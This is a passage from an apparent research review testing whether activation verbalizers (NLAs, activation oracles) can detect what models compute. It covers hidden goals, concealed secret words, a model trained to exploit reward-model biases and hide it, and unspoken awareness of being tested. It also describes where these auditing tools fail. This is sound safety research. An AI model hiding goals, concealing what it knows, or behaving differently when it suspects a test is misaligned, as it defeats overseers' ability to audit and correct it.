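Simple arithmetic gives a better reason to expect little reward. Say an activation varies equally along 4,000 directions, and one of them encodes how easily the model can be swayed. An explanation that conveyed this perfectly would raise the FVE by at most

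$$\frac{1}{4000} = 0.00025$$

A verbalizer with a limited number of words would do better to spend them on the topic.

Sood's study is small and covers only two of the smaller released NLAs. A classifier that counts words may also miss an effect that the explanations describe in varied phrasing. Sood tried using a language model as a judge instead, and first tested it by planting a unique word in every swayed explanation. Given pairs of one swayed and one unswayed explanation, the judge picked the swayed one only 43% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma, where guessing would give 50%, so Sood dropped the judge. Many other studies of verbalizers rely on such judges without testing them this way.

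### Calculations that the model never wrote out

An answer can also depend on steps inside the model. In the case of the misreported tool result, an NLA correctly indicated that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool. To test how reliably NLAs reveal such steps, researchers gave about 900 competition maths problems to three open models with 7, 27 and 70 billion parameters. The models had to answer without any written working, so they did their reasoning in a single forward pass (one trip through the layers). Claude Opus 4.7 then graded the NLA's explanation of the last token before the answer.

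Asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), Gemma 3 27B answered 2, and the verbalizer's explanation contained the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer. Explanations this coherent were rare. More often, the model's answer appeared among several other numbers, with nothing to single it out.

Even a coherent explanation leaves open whether the model used the steps it describes. When Gemma had to give the number of diagonals of an octagon, the explanation contained the answer, 20, and the general formula

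$$\frac{n(n-3)}{2}$$

The formula first appeared in explanations of layer 38 and the answer in explanations of layer 39, as we would expect if Gemma used the formula. However, Gemma may have retrieved the memorized fact that an octagon has 20 diagonals, and retrieved the formula alongside it without using it. The verbalizer could also have decoded the problem and the answer from the activation and filled in the steps itself. The NLAs' reconstructions were too inaccurate to rule that out.

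Wrong answers are a harder test, because a verbalizer can't explain them by filling in the correct method. Only two of Gemma's 763 wrong answers had an explanation that pointed fairly clearly to the mistake. One problem was to find the smallest $n$ for which $2^n - 1$ and $2^n + 1$ are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them.

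The researchers edited this explanation to mention powers of two instead, steered with the difference, and Gemma answered 6. This is only weak evidence that the confusion caused the error, because almost any disturbance of that size seems to give Gemma about the same chance of correcting itself. When the researchers tried such edits on 65 problems, steering with a problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, and steering with the edit from a random other problem corrected 10.

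Some of the NLA's omissions may be because Gemma had not yet computed an answer at the layer the NLA reads. At that layer, a rough probe for the start of Gemma's answer did no better than always guessing "1". The researchers also tried an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B, the kind that had failed to predict answers in the earlier arithmetic test. Its explanations were tidier, but some were fluent solutions to a different problem.

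### Predicting a story before the model writes it

*Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (Bai, 2026) compared NLAs and activation oracles with self-report, which means asking the model. In the main task, the model receives a prompt such as "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper", and each method has to predict features of the story, such as its length or a character's name. An oracle trained on this task did about as well as a copy of the model trained to predict its own stories without any inserted activations, so the activations added little.

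An NLA can't take questions as input, so Bai had a language model extract predictions from its explanations and discard any that merely repeated the prompt. Of the remaining predictions, 60.8% came true. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because some predictions are easy to guess, such as that a story about a lighthouse keeper will include a storm.

The methods also produced different information. More than 95% of the questions about the stories had no answer in the NLA's explanations. When Bai turned the NLA's predictions into questions, trained self-report agreed with the actual story 47.7% of the time and the trained oracle 27.3%. If one method reports something that another omits, the omission is therefore not strong evidence against the report.

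Bai also asked whether the methods could detect that a prompt came from a test. One oracle cited the mention of a "specific layer" as a reason to suspect a test, but the layer number appears in the oracle's own prompt, and the target model never saw it. A verbalizer can therefore attribute a judgment to evidence the target never had, though oracles with broader training did not make this mistake.

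### Predicting the effect of an edit to the prompt

Predicting a story doesn't require knowing what caused any part of it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge of causes more directly. They had an AI agent search ordinary conversations for odd model behaviour and then edit the prompts to find what caused it.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It wrongly described the function's range in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

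The researchers turned such results into claims that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the rest. Another language model then judged each claim, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and an interpretability tool. The table gives AUROCs for the 1,294 claims about Gemma.

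| Model judging the claims | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the three models, and the NLA made Gemini much worse. The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the content that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only three of the 479 true claims. Vaguer supporting hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and these hints alone predict the right verdict with an AUROC of 0.60. That is close to Sood's result, although the two studies used different NLAs and very different tasks.

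A verbalizer's report can also draw attention away from the cause. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", a default value it copied from the description of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations were about giving examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one. With these explanations, the model judging the claim concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but the change stopped Gemma from filling in "xqc". With only the transcript, the judge had leaned towards the right verdict.

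Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also question how much NLAs helped in the published case studies. They described four of the odd behaviours, without the causes, to two Claude models whose training ended before the NLA paper appeared. Each model listed five possible causes, and repeated this ten times. The NLA's suggested cause was among the first three at least 60% of the time, and for the misreported tool result it came first every time. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, an auditor may be able to get some of an NLA's useful hypotheses by asking a good model.

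This evaluation favours the transcript, because every cause it tests is in the prompt. It also excludes steering and patching, which could approximate the experiment whose result the model had to predict. Within those limits, it is strong evidence that current verbalizers don't report effects, because the researchers varied the tools' settings widely and found no benefit.

### Training on the results of interventions

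A natural remedy is to run many interventions, record what happens, and train a model to predict the results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with activation patching. They made each training example roughly as follows:

1. Run the target model on "Paris is the capital of", with a list of possible answers, and record its answer.
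2. Run it on "Rome is the capital of" and save the activation at one token, averaged over a block of neighbouring layers.
3. Run the Paris prompt again with the saved vector inserted at the same token and layers, and record the new answer.
4. Give an explainer model the Paris prompt, the saved vector and its location, and train it to output whether the answer changes and what it changes to.

With $x$ for the prompt, $v$ for the saved vector, $\ell$ and $t$ for its layers and token, and $E$ for the measured result, the training loss is

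$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\text{explainer}}(E \mid x, v, \ell, t)\big]$$

An explainer would do badly on this loss if it correctly recognised that the vector was about Rome but wrongly predicted that the answer would change to Italy. The loss therefore does not reward a description just for being true of the activation, which is necessary for training an explainer to report what the model uses.

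For a second task, the researchers added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions. They recorded the target's answer with and without the hint and trained the explainer to predict how removing the hint would affect the answer. The table shows how often explainers of Qwen3-8B got the whole result right, including the new answer.

| Explainer | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
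| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training clearly works, but it is less clear that the explainer uses the activation. When Li, Guo and colleagues trained a Qwen explainer without the activation, it still scored 59.9% on patching, compared with 64.0% when trained with it. Most of its success must therefore have come from the prompt and general knowledge of the target.

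That general knowledge probably includes where patches tend to change the answer. In the Llama test data, replacing the last token of the subject (here, the city) in the earliest block of layers changed the answer in 449 of 478 cases, but doing so in the last block changed it in 21 of 77. By the paper's counts, a rule that used only the layers and the kind of token, and predicted whichever result was more common in training, would score about 74 out of 100 on predicting whether the answer changes. The trained Llama explainer scored 77.5 with the vector and 73.9 without it. What the explainer learned about locations is true of the model, but an auditor can't learn much from it about a particular activation.

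The hint task has a different shortcut. An explainer that is a copy of the target can predict what the target would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. This may be a good way to find out whether the hint mattered, but the explainer is then repeating the experiment internally and not reporting anything from the original run.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model does?

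Li, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen explained Qwen better than Llama did, and Llama explained Llama better than Qwen did, by 48.6% to 41.7% on patching and by 63.8% to 56.7% on hints. They call this advantage privileged access. They also trained models to describe directions in Llama 3.1 8B's activations. Llama 3.1 scored 76.2 out of 100, the closely related Llama 3 scored 77.0, and Qwen scored 70.3. Llama 3's score supports the view in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the advantage comes from having similar internal representations.

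Karvonen, Ong and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same two models on their more varied prompt edits. They trained each model on roughly 24,000 claims about itself and an equal number about the other. This time the models predicted themselves no better than they predicted each other. The researchers aren't sure why, but they suggest that the advantage in self-prediction may be fragile, or that a varied task needs more data before it appears.

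Other evidence is also mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their output is) than at predicting other models'. They conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but not reliable.

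A follow-up study offers the best evidence that trained explanations can depend on what produces the behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how its original version responded to hints. A penalty kept the model's behaviour close to the original's, but it still drifted somewhat. When the original and trained models would respond differently, 79% of the explanations matched the trained model, even though every training label described the original.

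The researchers then patched activations at many layers and tokens. Patches that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that the two depend on many of the same activations. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations matched the original version's behaviour better than its own. However, these models explained their own answers in ordinary text rather than reading activations from another run, and each was trained and tested on a single kind of cue.

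### Accurate reports that bypass their subject

Training a model on measured values doesn't ensure that its reports depend on what they describe. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report how strongly a chosen neuron had fired at a given token. The reports were accurate on new text, but when the researchers overwrote the neuron's activation with a different value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other information that normally accompanies it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

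Their solution is to overwrite the neuron during training too. If $a$ is the neuron's activation, $\hat a$ the model's report and $v$ a random value, part of the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{error}\big(\hat a(x \mid do(a = v)),\, v\big)\big]$$

The model can no longer infer the value from the surrounding text, so it has to get it from the neuron. This made the reports follow the overwritten values much better, especially in the middle layers, and made them more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text.

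The improvement carried over to new token positions but not to neurons or layers absent from the training. The researchers hoped that identifying SAE features by a description of their meaning would help. The models could then report new features on ordinary text, but their reports did not reflect interventions on those features. An auditor looking for something unexpected will usually be asking about content that was not in the training.

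### Outside the trained interventions

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models on the measured effects of their varied prompt edits. The models also became better at judging whether a planted hint had changed an answer, a task that was not in their training. On new prompt edits, they came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the transcript. This is a large gain for an 8-billion-parameter model, but an auditor who already has Opus would learn little new from it.

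These models answer yes or no about a cause that someone else has named. Results were weaker for models trained to write open-ended explanations. After this training, a 397-billion-parameter model attributed its answers to hints more accurately (0.68, up from 0.59), but the 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. For other behaviours, the explanations helped weak models predict what an edit would do but misled strong ones, because the confident, specific claims in the explanations were often wrong.

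An auditor who can name a possible cause and rerun the prompt without it can measure its effect directly. A verbalizer's reports of what the model used would be most valuable when no edit to the prompt isolates the cause. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model's reply was affected by an unstated representation of the prompt as a possible test. Training labels for such cases would have to come from editing the activations, which requires first knowing which part of them encodes that the prompt may be a test.

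## Can verbalizers find hidden goals and planted secrets?

An auditor also wants to find goals that don't affect the current reply. Suppose a model secretly aims to steer users towards one airline. When a user asks about the weather in Lisbon, a verbalizer might report this aim from an activation in that conversation, even if editing the aim out of the activation wouldn't change the answer. The aim would then count as decodable but unused, though the auditor would still have found what they were looking for.

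### Knowing about a goal, having it and acting on it

A model *knows about* a goal if it holds information about that goal. For example, any model trained on enough business news knows that a company could use a chatbot to promote its flights. A model *has* a goal if the goal changes its behaviour in at least some situations. It is *acting on* the goal if the goal is changing its current reply.

These differences fit the earlier test for use. Take a behaviour $B$ that would serve the goal, such as recommending the airline. For a prompt $x$, let $h_x$ be the activation at some layer and token, and $h_x^{*}$ the same activation without the goal's content. The effect of that content is

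$$E(x) = P(B \mid h_x) - P(B \mid h_x^{*})$$

The model is acting on the goal if $E$ is above zero for the current prompt, and it has the goal if $E$ is above zero for at least one prompt it might receive. If it only encodes information about the goal, $E$ is zero for every prompt, although that information may affect other behaviour, such as its answer to a question about airline marketing.

A dormant goal and mere knowledge both give zero on the weather prompt. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a prompt that activates the goal. A verbalizer's report can suggest which prompts to try.

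### Auditing the chocolate-loving model

The main test of NLAs on a hidden goal uses the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that favors chocolate in recipes. Its creators wanted a model whose goal is to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases all reward models supposedly share. These range from harmless ones, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

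The model also began to show biases that this further training had not rewarded. Forty-seven separate habits would not explain that, so there is good reason to think the model has the goal and doesn't merely know about it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent, run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate the model. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it lacked knowledge of the earlier research on the model. The agent could talk to the model and, in some runs, also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's final report, which succeeded if it established that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented biases of reward models.

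Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time. Anthropic reports that agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the reply, and found explanations that described this as an instance of "known reward model biases". These explanations were most common at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The SAE had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for their common cause.

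Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. An NLA did not help them. Agents that could search all of the training data did worse because they assumed that the problem came from the later stages and mostly looked there. An NLA improved their results. Auditors therefore gain most from an NLA when they have no documents to search that reveal the cause, or when they are looking in the wrong place. The NLA mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

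A success rate of about 13% may sound low, but an auditor can repeat the audit. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one win in ten would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{10} \approx 0.75$$

The runs share one NLA and one target model, so they may well fail for the same reason. An auditor who doesn't know the answer would also have to work out which of the ten reports to believe.

### How the grading and the layer affected the result

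Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took their grading instructions from an earlier study of the same model. They thought these instructions gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause that counts it. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions until Claude's grades agreed with theirs. They used the final version for every run.

The clause is reasonable, since an agent without the training data has few other ways to establish what the model knows. However, under the clause, an explanation that labels the chocolate as reward-model bias counts as evidence that the target model labels it that way too, which is the inference in dispute. The grader applied the same instructions to agents with SAEs, so the clause alone can't explain the gap, but it does favour a tool that writes sentences about causes over one that lists features.

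The condition for winning also concerns what the model knows. An agent could win by showing that the model puts chocolate in recipes and knows about reward-model biases, without showing that this knowledge causes it to add the chocolate. It would be useful to test a model trained directly on the 47 habits but not on the Oxford documents. If an NLA's explanation for that model also cited reward models as the cause, the explanation would be an inference from the habits.

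The result depended heavily on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model, the usual depth in this research, mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier research to guide the choice of layer, and at the usual depth would probably have missed the goal despite finding the biases.

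### Reading or remembering

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on ordinary text that did not include the invented documents. But they built it from the altered model, as they would when auditing a real model, so its weights contained what the altered model had learned about the Oxford study. Given an activation from a chocolate omelette recipe, the verbalizer may decode "this exploits a reward-model bias" from the activation, or it may decode only "chocolate in an omelette" and supply the rest from its weights.

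The researchers acknowledge that the verbalizer has this implicit knowledge, and interpret the result as NLA training eliciting what the altered model had learned. Explanations sometimes mentioned the Oxford study itself, even for general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?" Mentions of reward models generally became more frequent during NLA training. This could mean that the verbalizer was getting better at reading activations, or that training was weakening a tendency to conceal that it had inherited along with the knowledge.

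The reconstructor can't resolve this, because it is also a copy of the altered model and may likewise associate chocolate with the Oxford study.

A verbalizer that recalls the study from its own weights provides nearly as good evidence of what the altered model has learned as one that reads it from the activations. The NLA's training text never mentioned the study, so the verbalizer must have inherited that information from the altered model. But such recall is no evidence of what the model was computing when it wrote the recipe.

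A researcher could separate the two by pairing verbalizers from the altered model and the original Haiku 3.5 with activations from each model. Both models would process the same text, such as the altered model's chocolate omelette recipe. The table shows whether the explanations should mention reward-model bias for each pairing.

| Verbalizer built from | Activations from | If the verbalizer reads it | If the verbalizer remembers it |
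|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model | Altered model | Yes | Yes |
| Altered model | Original model | No | Yes |
| Original model | Altered model | Yes | No |

The published experiment corresponds to the first row, where both accounts predict the same result. The second row is the most informative. Write $r(V, T)$ for the share of explanations that mention reward-model bias when a verbalizer built from $V$ reads activations from $T$. The part that depends on the activations is then

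$$r(\text{altered}, \text{altered}) - r(\text{altered}, \text{original})$$

In the third row, a positive result would be strong evidence of reading, but a negative one would be hard to interpret. The original model's training data covered reward models but not the Oxford study, so the model may be unable to describe what the activation encodes. The experiment looks feasible because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully.

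### Secrets that the oracle never learned

Activation oracles have already passed a test much like the one in the third row. Karvonen and colleagues applied them to models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. As with the invented people in PersonaQA, they had trained the oracles only on the ordinary version of each model, so the oracles could not have learned the secrets during training.

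Twenty of these models, all copies of Gemma 2 9B, play Taboo, a game in which a player gives clues to a word without saying it. Each model has its own secret word, such as "gold" or "cloud", which did not appear in its fine-tuning data. The researchers ran the models on prompts designed to extract the word, recorded the activations, and asked the oracle one direct question. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

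A version of Llama 3.3 70B had learned to follow instructions written in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, without revealing them. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. This is weaker evidence of reading, because the encoded instruction is in the prompt and an oracle that recovered it could in principle decode it itself.

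The remaining models had learned to treat every user as a man, or every user as a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. On these models, an oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions was right 91% of the time with the best learning rate (a setting for how quickly the oracle changes during training) and 65% of the time with the second-best. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. A poor result may therefore reflect how the researchers trained the oracle.

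These tests are easier than a real audit in some ways. The researchers told the oracle in the question that there was a secret. They also wrote two versions of each question and kept the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts, which requires knowing the right answers. On one of the three kinds of model, the oracle did worse than a method that uses no activations, in which the model continues a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is".

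In a more open-ended audit, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on equal parts ordinary chat and bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt, gave the difference to the oracle, and asked it to describe "what is happening in this text". An auditing agent then used the oracle's answer to guess how the model had changed. The agent scored 2 out of 5 on average, about the same as with an earlier method that needed much more tuning.

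A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky investments. A higher score requires noticing that something was wrong with the model. Five of the six models behaved well on other subjects, so there may have been little else to find. But identifying the subject of a model's training doesn't identify its goal. The agent might have written a similar report about a model fine-tuned to warn people about risky investments.

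### The same text with different secrets

Torrielli and colleagues tested NLAs with the stricter comparison described earlier, which uses identical prompts and unchanged verbalizers. They made twelve target models by fine-tuning four base models to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow". The table gives the share of explanations that named one of these words at tokens where the text was the same for all three secrets.

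| Base model | Own secret word | Either of the other two words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

At one token of a prompt asking for the secret word, the explanation for the moon model mentioned facts about "the moon/planet", the one for the ship model mentioned word associations for "ship", and the one for the snow model mentioned snow, ice and weather.

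The verbalizer could sometimes name the word from activations computed before the model replied. With Llama, 21% of explanations at tokens in the user's message named it, compared with 15% at tokens in the reply, so the verbalizer wasn't just inferring the word from clues in the reply. It may still have inferred the word from related concepts, if the model was already preparing its clues.

To avoid reading every token, Torrielli and colleagues ranked tokens by their place in the chat format. Reading only the top-ranked 5% still found a relevant explanation in 96% of the Taboo conversations where reading every token would have found one. The figure fell to 57% when they required three relevant explanations, so an auditor who wants a claim to recur before trusting it has to read many more tokens. They also trained the ranking on conversations with known secrets, and the best positions may differ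 for an unknown goal.

Lies were much harder to detect than secret words. The same study ran NLAs on honest and dishonest replies. For Llama, 4.5% of the explanations in dishonest replies mentioned deception or concealment, compared with 0.6% in honest ones. Most explanations that mentioned either came from conversations where the system prompt had told the model to lie, and 67.5% came from the system message itself. The verbalizer was mostly describing deception that the auditor could have read about in the prompt, whereas a hidden goal would come with no such instruction.

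### Oracles that learn not to report a secret

A verbalizer built from the altered model may remember a secret that model learned. Starting from the original model and training the verbalizer on the altered model's activations might avoid this, while still letting it adapt to the altered model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this approach on copies of Qwen3-8B that each hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. For each copy, Bersia and Gaintseva trained an oracle on its activations, using Karvonen and colleagues' recipe. They also trained one on the original model's activations.

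Oracles trained on a target model's own activations were usually the worst at finding its secret word, such as "leaf" for the leaf model, though they should have been the best. The table shows how often the oracles named the exact word, averaged over the five words, for target models that were fine-tuned only on Taboo and gave clues willingly.

| What the target model was doing | Oracle trained on the ordinary model | Oracle trained on a model with a different secret | Oracle trained on a model with the same secret |
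|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Answering attempts to extract the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Responding to a request to think of the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed, neutral reply | 68% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline figures are those in the first row, although it describes them as averages over all the conditions.

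The training questions probably taught the oracle to ignore the secret word. The leaf model's activations carry traces of "leaf" whatever text it is processing, but "leaf" is almost never the right answer to a training question about that text. Bersia and Gaintseva found signs of this inside the oracles. When the target was giving a hint, a probe on a late layer of an oracle could identify the target's secret about 93% of the time, even if the oracle named the wrong word. Removing the effect of oracle training from layers 18 to 23 of the oracle made the right word 1.5 to 3 times as probable, though that test used only 20 activation samples per word.

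The blind spot is in the oracle, not the target model. On a single model trained to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle gave "leaf" less than a fifth of the probability that the ordinary oracle did, but gave "moon" about three quarters of the ordinary oracle's probability. The moon oracle gave "moon" less than half of the ordinary oracle's probability and "leaf" slightly more than the ordinary oracle did.

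The size of the effect depends on how the target model learned its secret. When half of its fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, oracles with the same secret named the word in 66% of hints, and oracles with a different secret named it in 73%. For models that had learned to refuse requests for the word, the difference almost disappeared (37% versus 39%). Developers train real models on far more varied data, so blind spots may be milder with those models, but nobody has shown that yet.

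NLAs could develop a similar problem. If a goal leaves the same trace in every activation of the altered model, mentioning it doesn't increase the verbalizer's reward, just as the constant sentence about Carthage didn't. The NLA in the auditing game did mention reward models, perhaps because that content was much stronger at some tokens than at others. A verbalizer trained on the original model avoids both this problem and the inherited memory, but the auditor needs a version of the model from before it acquired the goal.

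### The fixed-text and off-topic controls

In the fixed-text control, Bersia and Gaintseva made every target model give the same neutral replies, such as "I understand." The replies contained no clues, yet the oracle trained on the ordinary model named the secret word 68% of the time. Like Torrielli and colleagues' comparison, this result is hard to explain by text inversion or guessing from hints in the reply. Even the oracles trained on models with a different secret mostly failed in this condition, so their loss of ability was not limited to one word.

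The off-topic control used questions like "What is 15 times 27?", and no oracle ever named the word. This is evidence against false alarms, since an oracle that answered "moon" by default would have been right some of the time. But it also means the oracles missed the word in the closest any of these studies comes to testing for a dormant goal.

Given the same off-topic activations, a linear probe could still identify the word a model was hiding with over 98% accuracy. Bersia and Gaintseva caution that the probe was trained on other activations from the same models, so it may have recognised each model by some side effect of fine-tuning that was unrelated to the hidden word.

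A second measurement gives better evidence that the word itself was there. The researchers averaged a fine-tuned model's activations over many off-topic prompts, subtracted the ordinary model's average, and converted the difference into a ranking of the 151,936 tokens in the model's vocabulary. For the models that were trained only on Taboo and gave clues willingly, "moon" ranked 352nd, "wave" 716th and "leaf" 734th. "Flag" ranked lower, and "book" did no better than chance. An auditor reading the list would not immediately pick out "moon", but it is very unlikely to rank that high by chance. Comparing a model with its earlier version may therefore reveal a dormant secret that an oracle misses when it reads one conversation at a time.

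### What a hit or a silence is worth

Torrielli and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much one explanation should change an auditor's mind. With Gemma 3 12B, an explanation at a given token names the model's own word 22.2% of the time and either of the other two words 0.34% of the time, or about 0.17% for each. If the auditor already suspects "moon" and the explanation names it, the odds on "moon" against another secret rise by a factor of

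$$\frac{0.222}{0.0017} \approx 130$$

If the explanation doesn't name it, the odds are multiplied by

$$\frac{1 - 0.222}{1 - 0.0017} \approx 0.78$$

so one silent explanation lowers them by only about a fifth. For Qwen2.5-7B the same calculation gives about 9 for a hit and 0.89 for a miss. A hit is worth much more than a silence in both models, but its value varies more than tenfold between them.

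An auditor of an unfamiliar model can't look these rates up, and usually has no particular word in mind. Of the thousands of words that could appear in an explanation, some will recur by chance or because the verbalizer tends to produce them. The auditor could estimate this background rate by running the same verbalizer on the original model with the same text. A word or motive that appears only for the altered model is worth investigating further.

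Silence would count for more if it accumulated over many tokens. Twenty independent misses on Gemma would multiply the odds by

$$0.78^{20} \approx 0.007$$

But a verbalizer that misses a secret on one prompt will often miss it on others too. When Bersia and Gaintseva's stricter models refused to reveal their word, even the oracle trained on the ordinary model almost never named it, however many prompts the researchers used. Oracles also often name the wrong word with high confidence, so an auditor can't rely on low confidence to flag a miss. Before treating a failure to find a secret as evidence that none exists, an auditor should plant a similar secret in a copy of the model and check that the verbalizer can find it under the same conditions. Even then, a real goal may leave a fainter trace in the activations than the planted secret.

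### Whether the secret drives the behaviour

None of these experiments changed the recovered secret in the target model and measured the effect on its behaviour. Bersia and Gaintseva intervened only on the oracle, so their result explains why the oracle does not output the secret word, but not what the target does with it.

We can partly answer this for the Taboo models from their behavior. The moon model gives different clues from the ship model, so something about its secret must affect its replies. But it may have learned to talk about night and tides without relying on the word "moon" at the layer and token that the verbalizer reads. The researchers supplied the fixed neutral replies themselves, so the word had no influence on that text. The oracle's success there shows that a verbalizer can find a secret even when the secret has no effect on what the model writes.

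The chocolate-loving model would be a better subject for an intervention. A researcher could delete the mention of reward-model bias from the NLA's explanation, steer with the difference at the layer before the middle, and count how many recipes still contain chocolate, using the controls described earlier for testing a claim. If the recipes still contained chocolate, this would not show that the goal is unused, because training rewarded the chocolate habit directly and the habit may no longer depend on the goal that first explained it.

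The biases that training did not reward offer a cleaner test, since the model has had less chance to turn them into habits. If deleting the content removed those biases but not the chocolate bias, the model's behaviour in new situations would depend on the goal, while its trained habits would persist without it. A developer would then have to remove both the goal and the habits.

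## Do verbalizers detect unspoken awareness of being tested?

Researchers can grade a verbalizer on a planted secret because they know the secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider detecting a production model's suspicion that it is being tested a key use of NLAs, but researchers don't know whether the model has that suspicion. So they change how suspicious the model ought to be and check whether the NLA's reports change to match.

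### Why auditors care

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves much as it would with real users, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Developers therefore count how often a model writes that it is being tested. This count misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 did (45.5% against 12.5%), but it mentioned being tested less often unprompted (2.3% against 11.0%). METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

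Asking a model afterward whether it suspected a test may prompt the suspicion. We also can't tell what the model suspected from the source of the original prompt, because a real user may be trying out a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training), and a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request.

### Fifty tokens from each transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and ran the NLA on each. A language model then graded each explanation on whether it showed awareness of being tested. If any of the 50 did, they counted the transcript as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

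That agreement shows that the grader interprets explanations as the researchers do, but not whether the explanations are right about the model. The researchers found it hard to separate explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a kind of task. They counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as showing awareness, but not "Indian chemistry exam format". GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions, and a model could recognise the style of its questions without concluding that anyone is testing it.

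Counting a transcript as aware on the strength of one explanation also magnifies small error rates. If each explanation has a chance $p$ of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a transcript is

$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

which is about 5% for $p = 0.1\%$ and about 40% for $p = 1\%$. The measure therefore needs a comparison with real use. In 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding agent, Claude Code, the NLA flagged two, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA had probably picked up the topic of the conversation and not a suspicion about it. Rates were also low on ordinary user conversations and on conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as jailbreak attempts.

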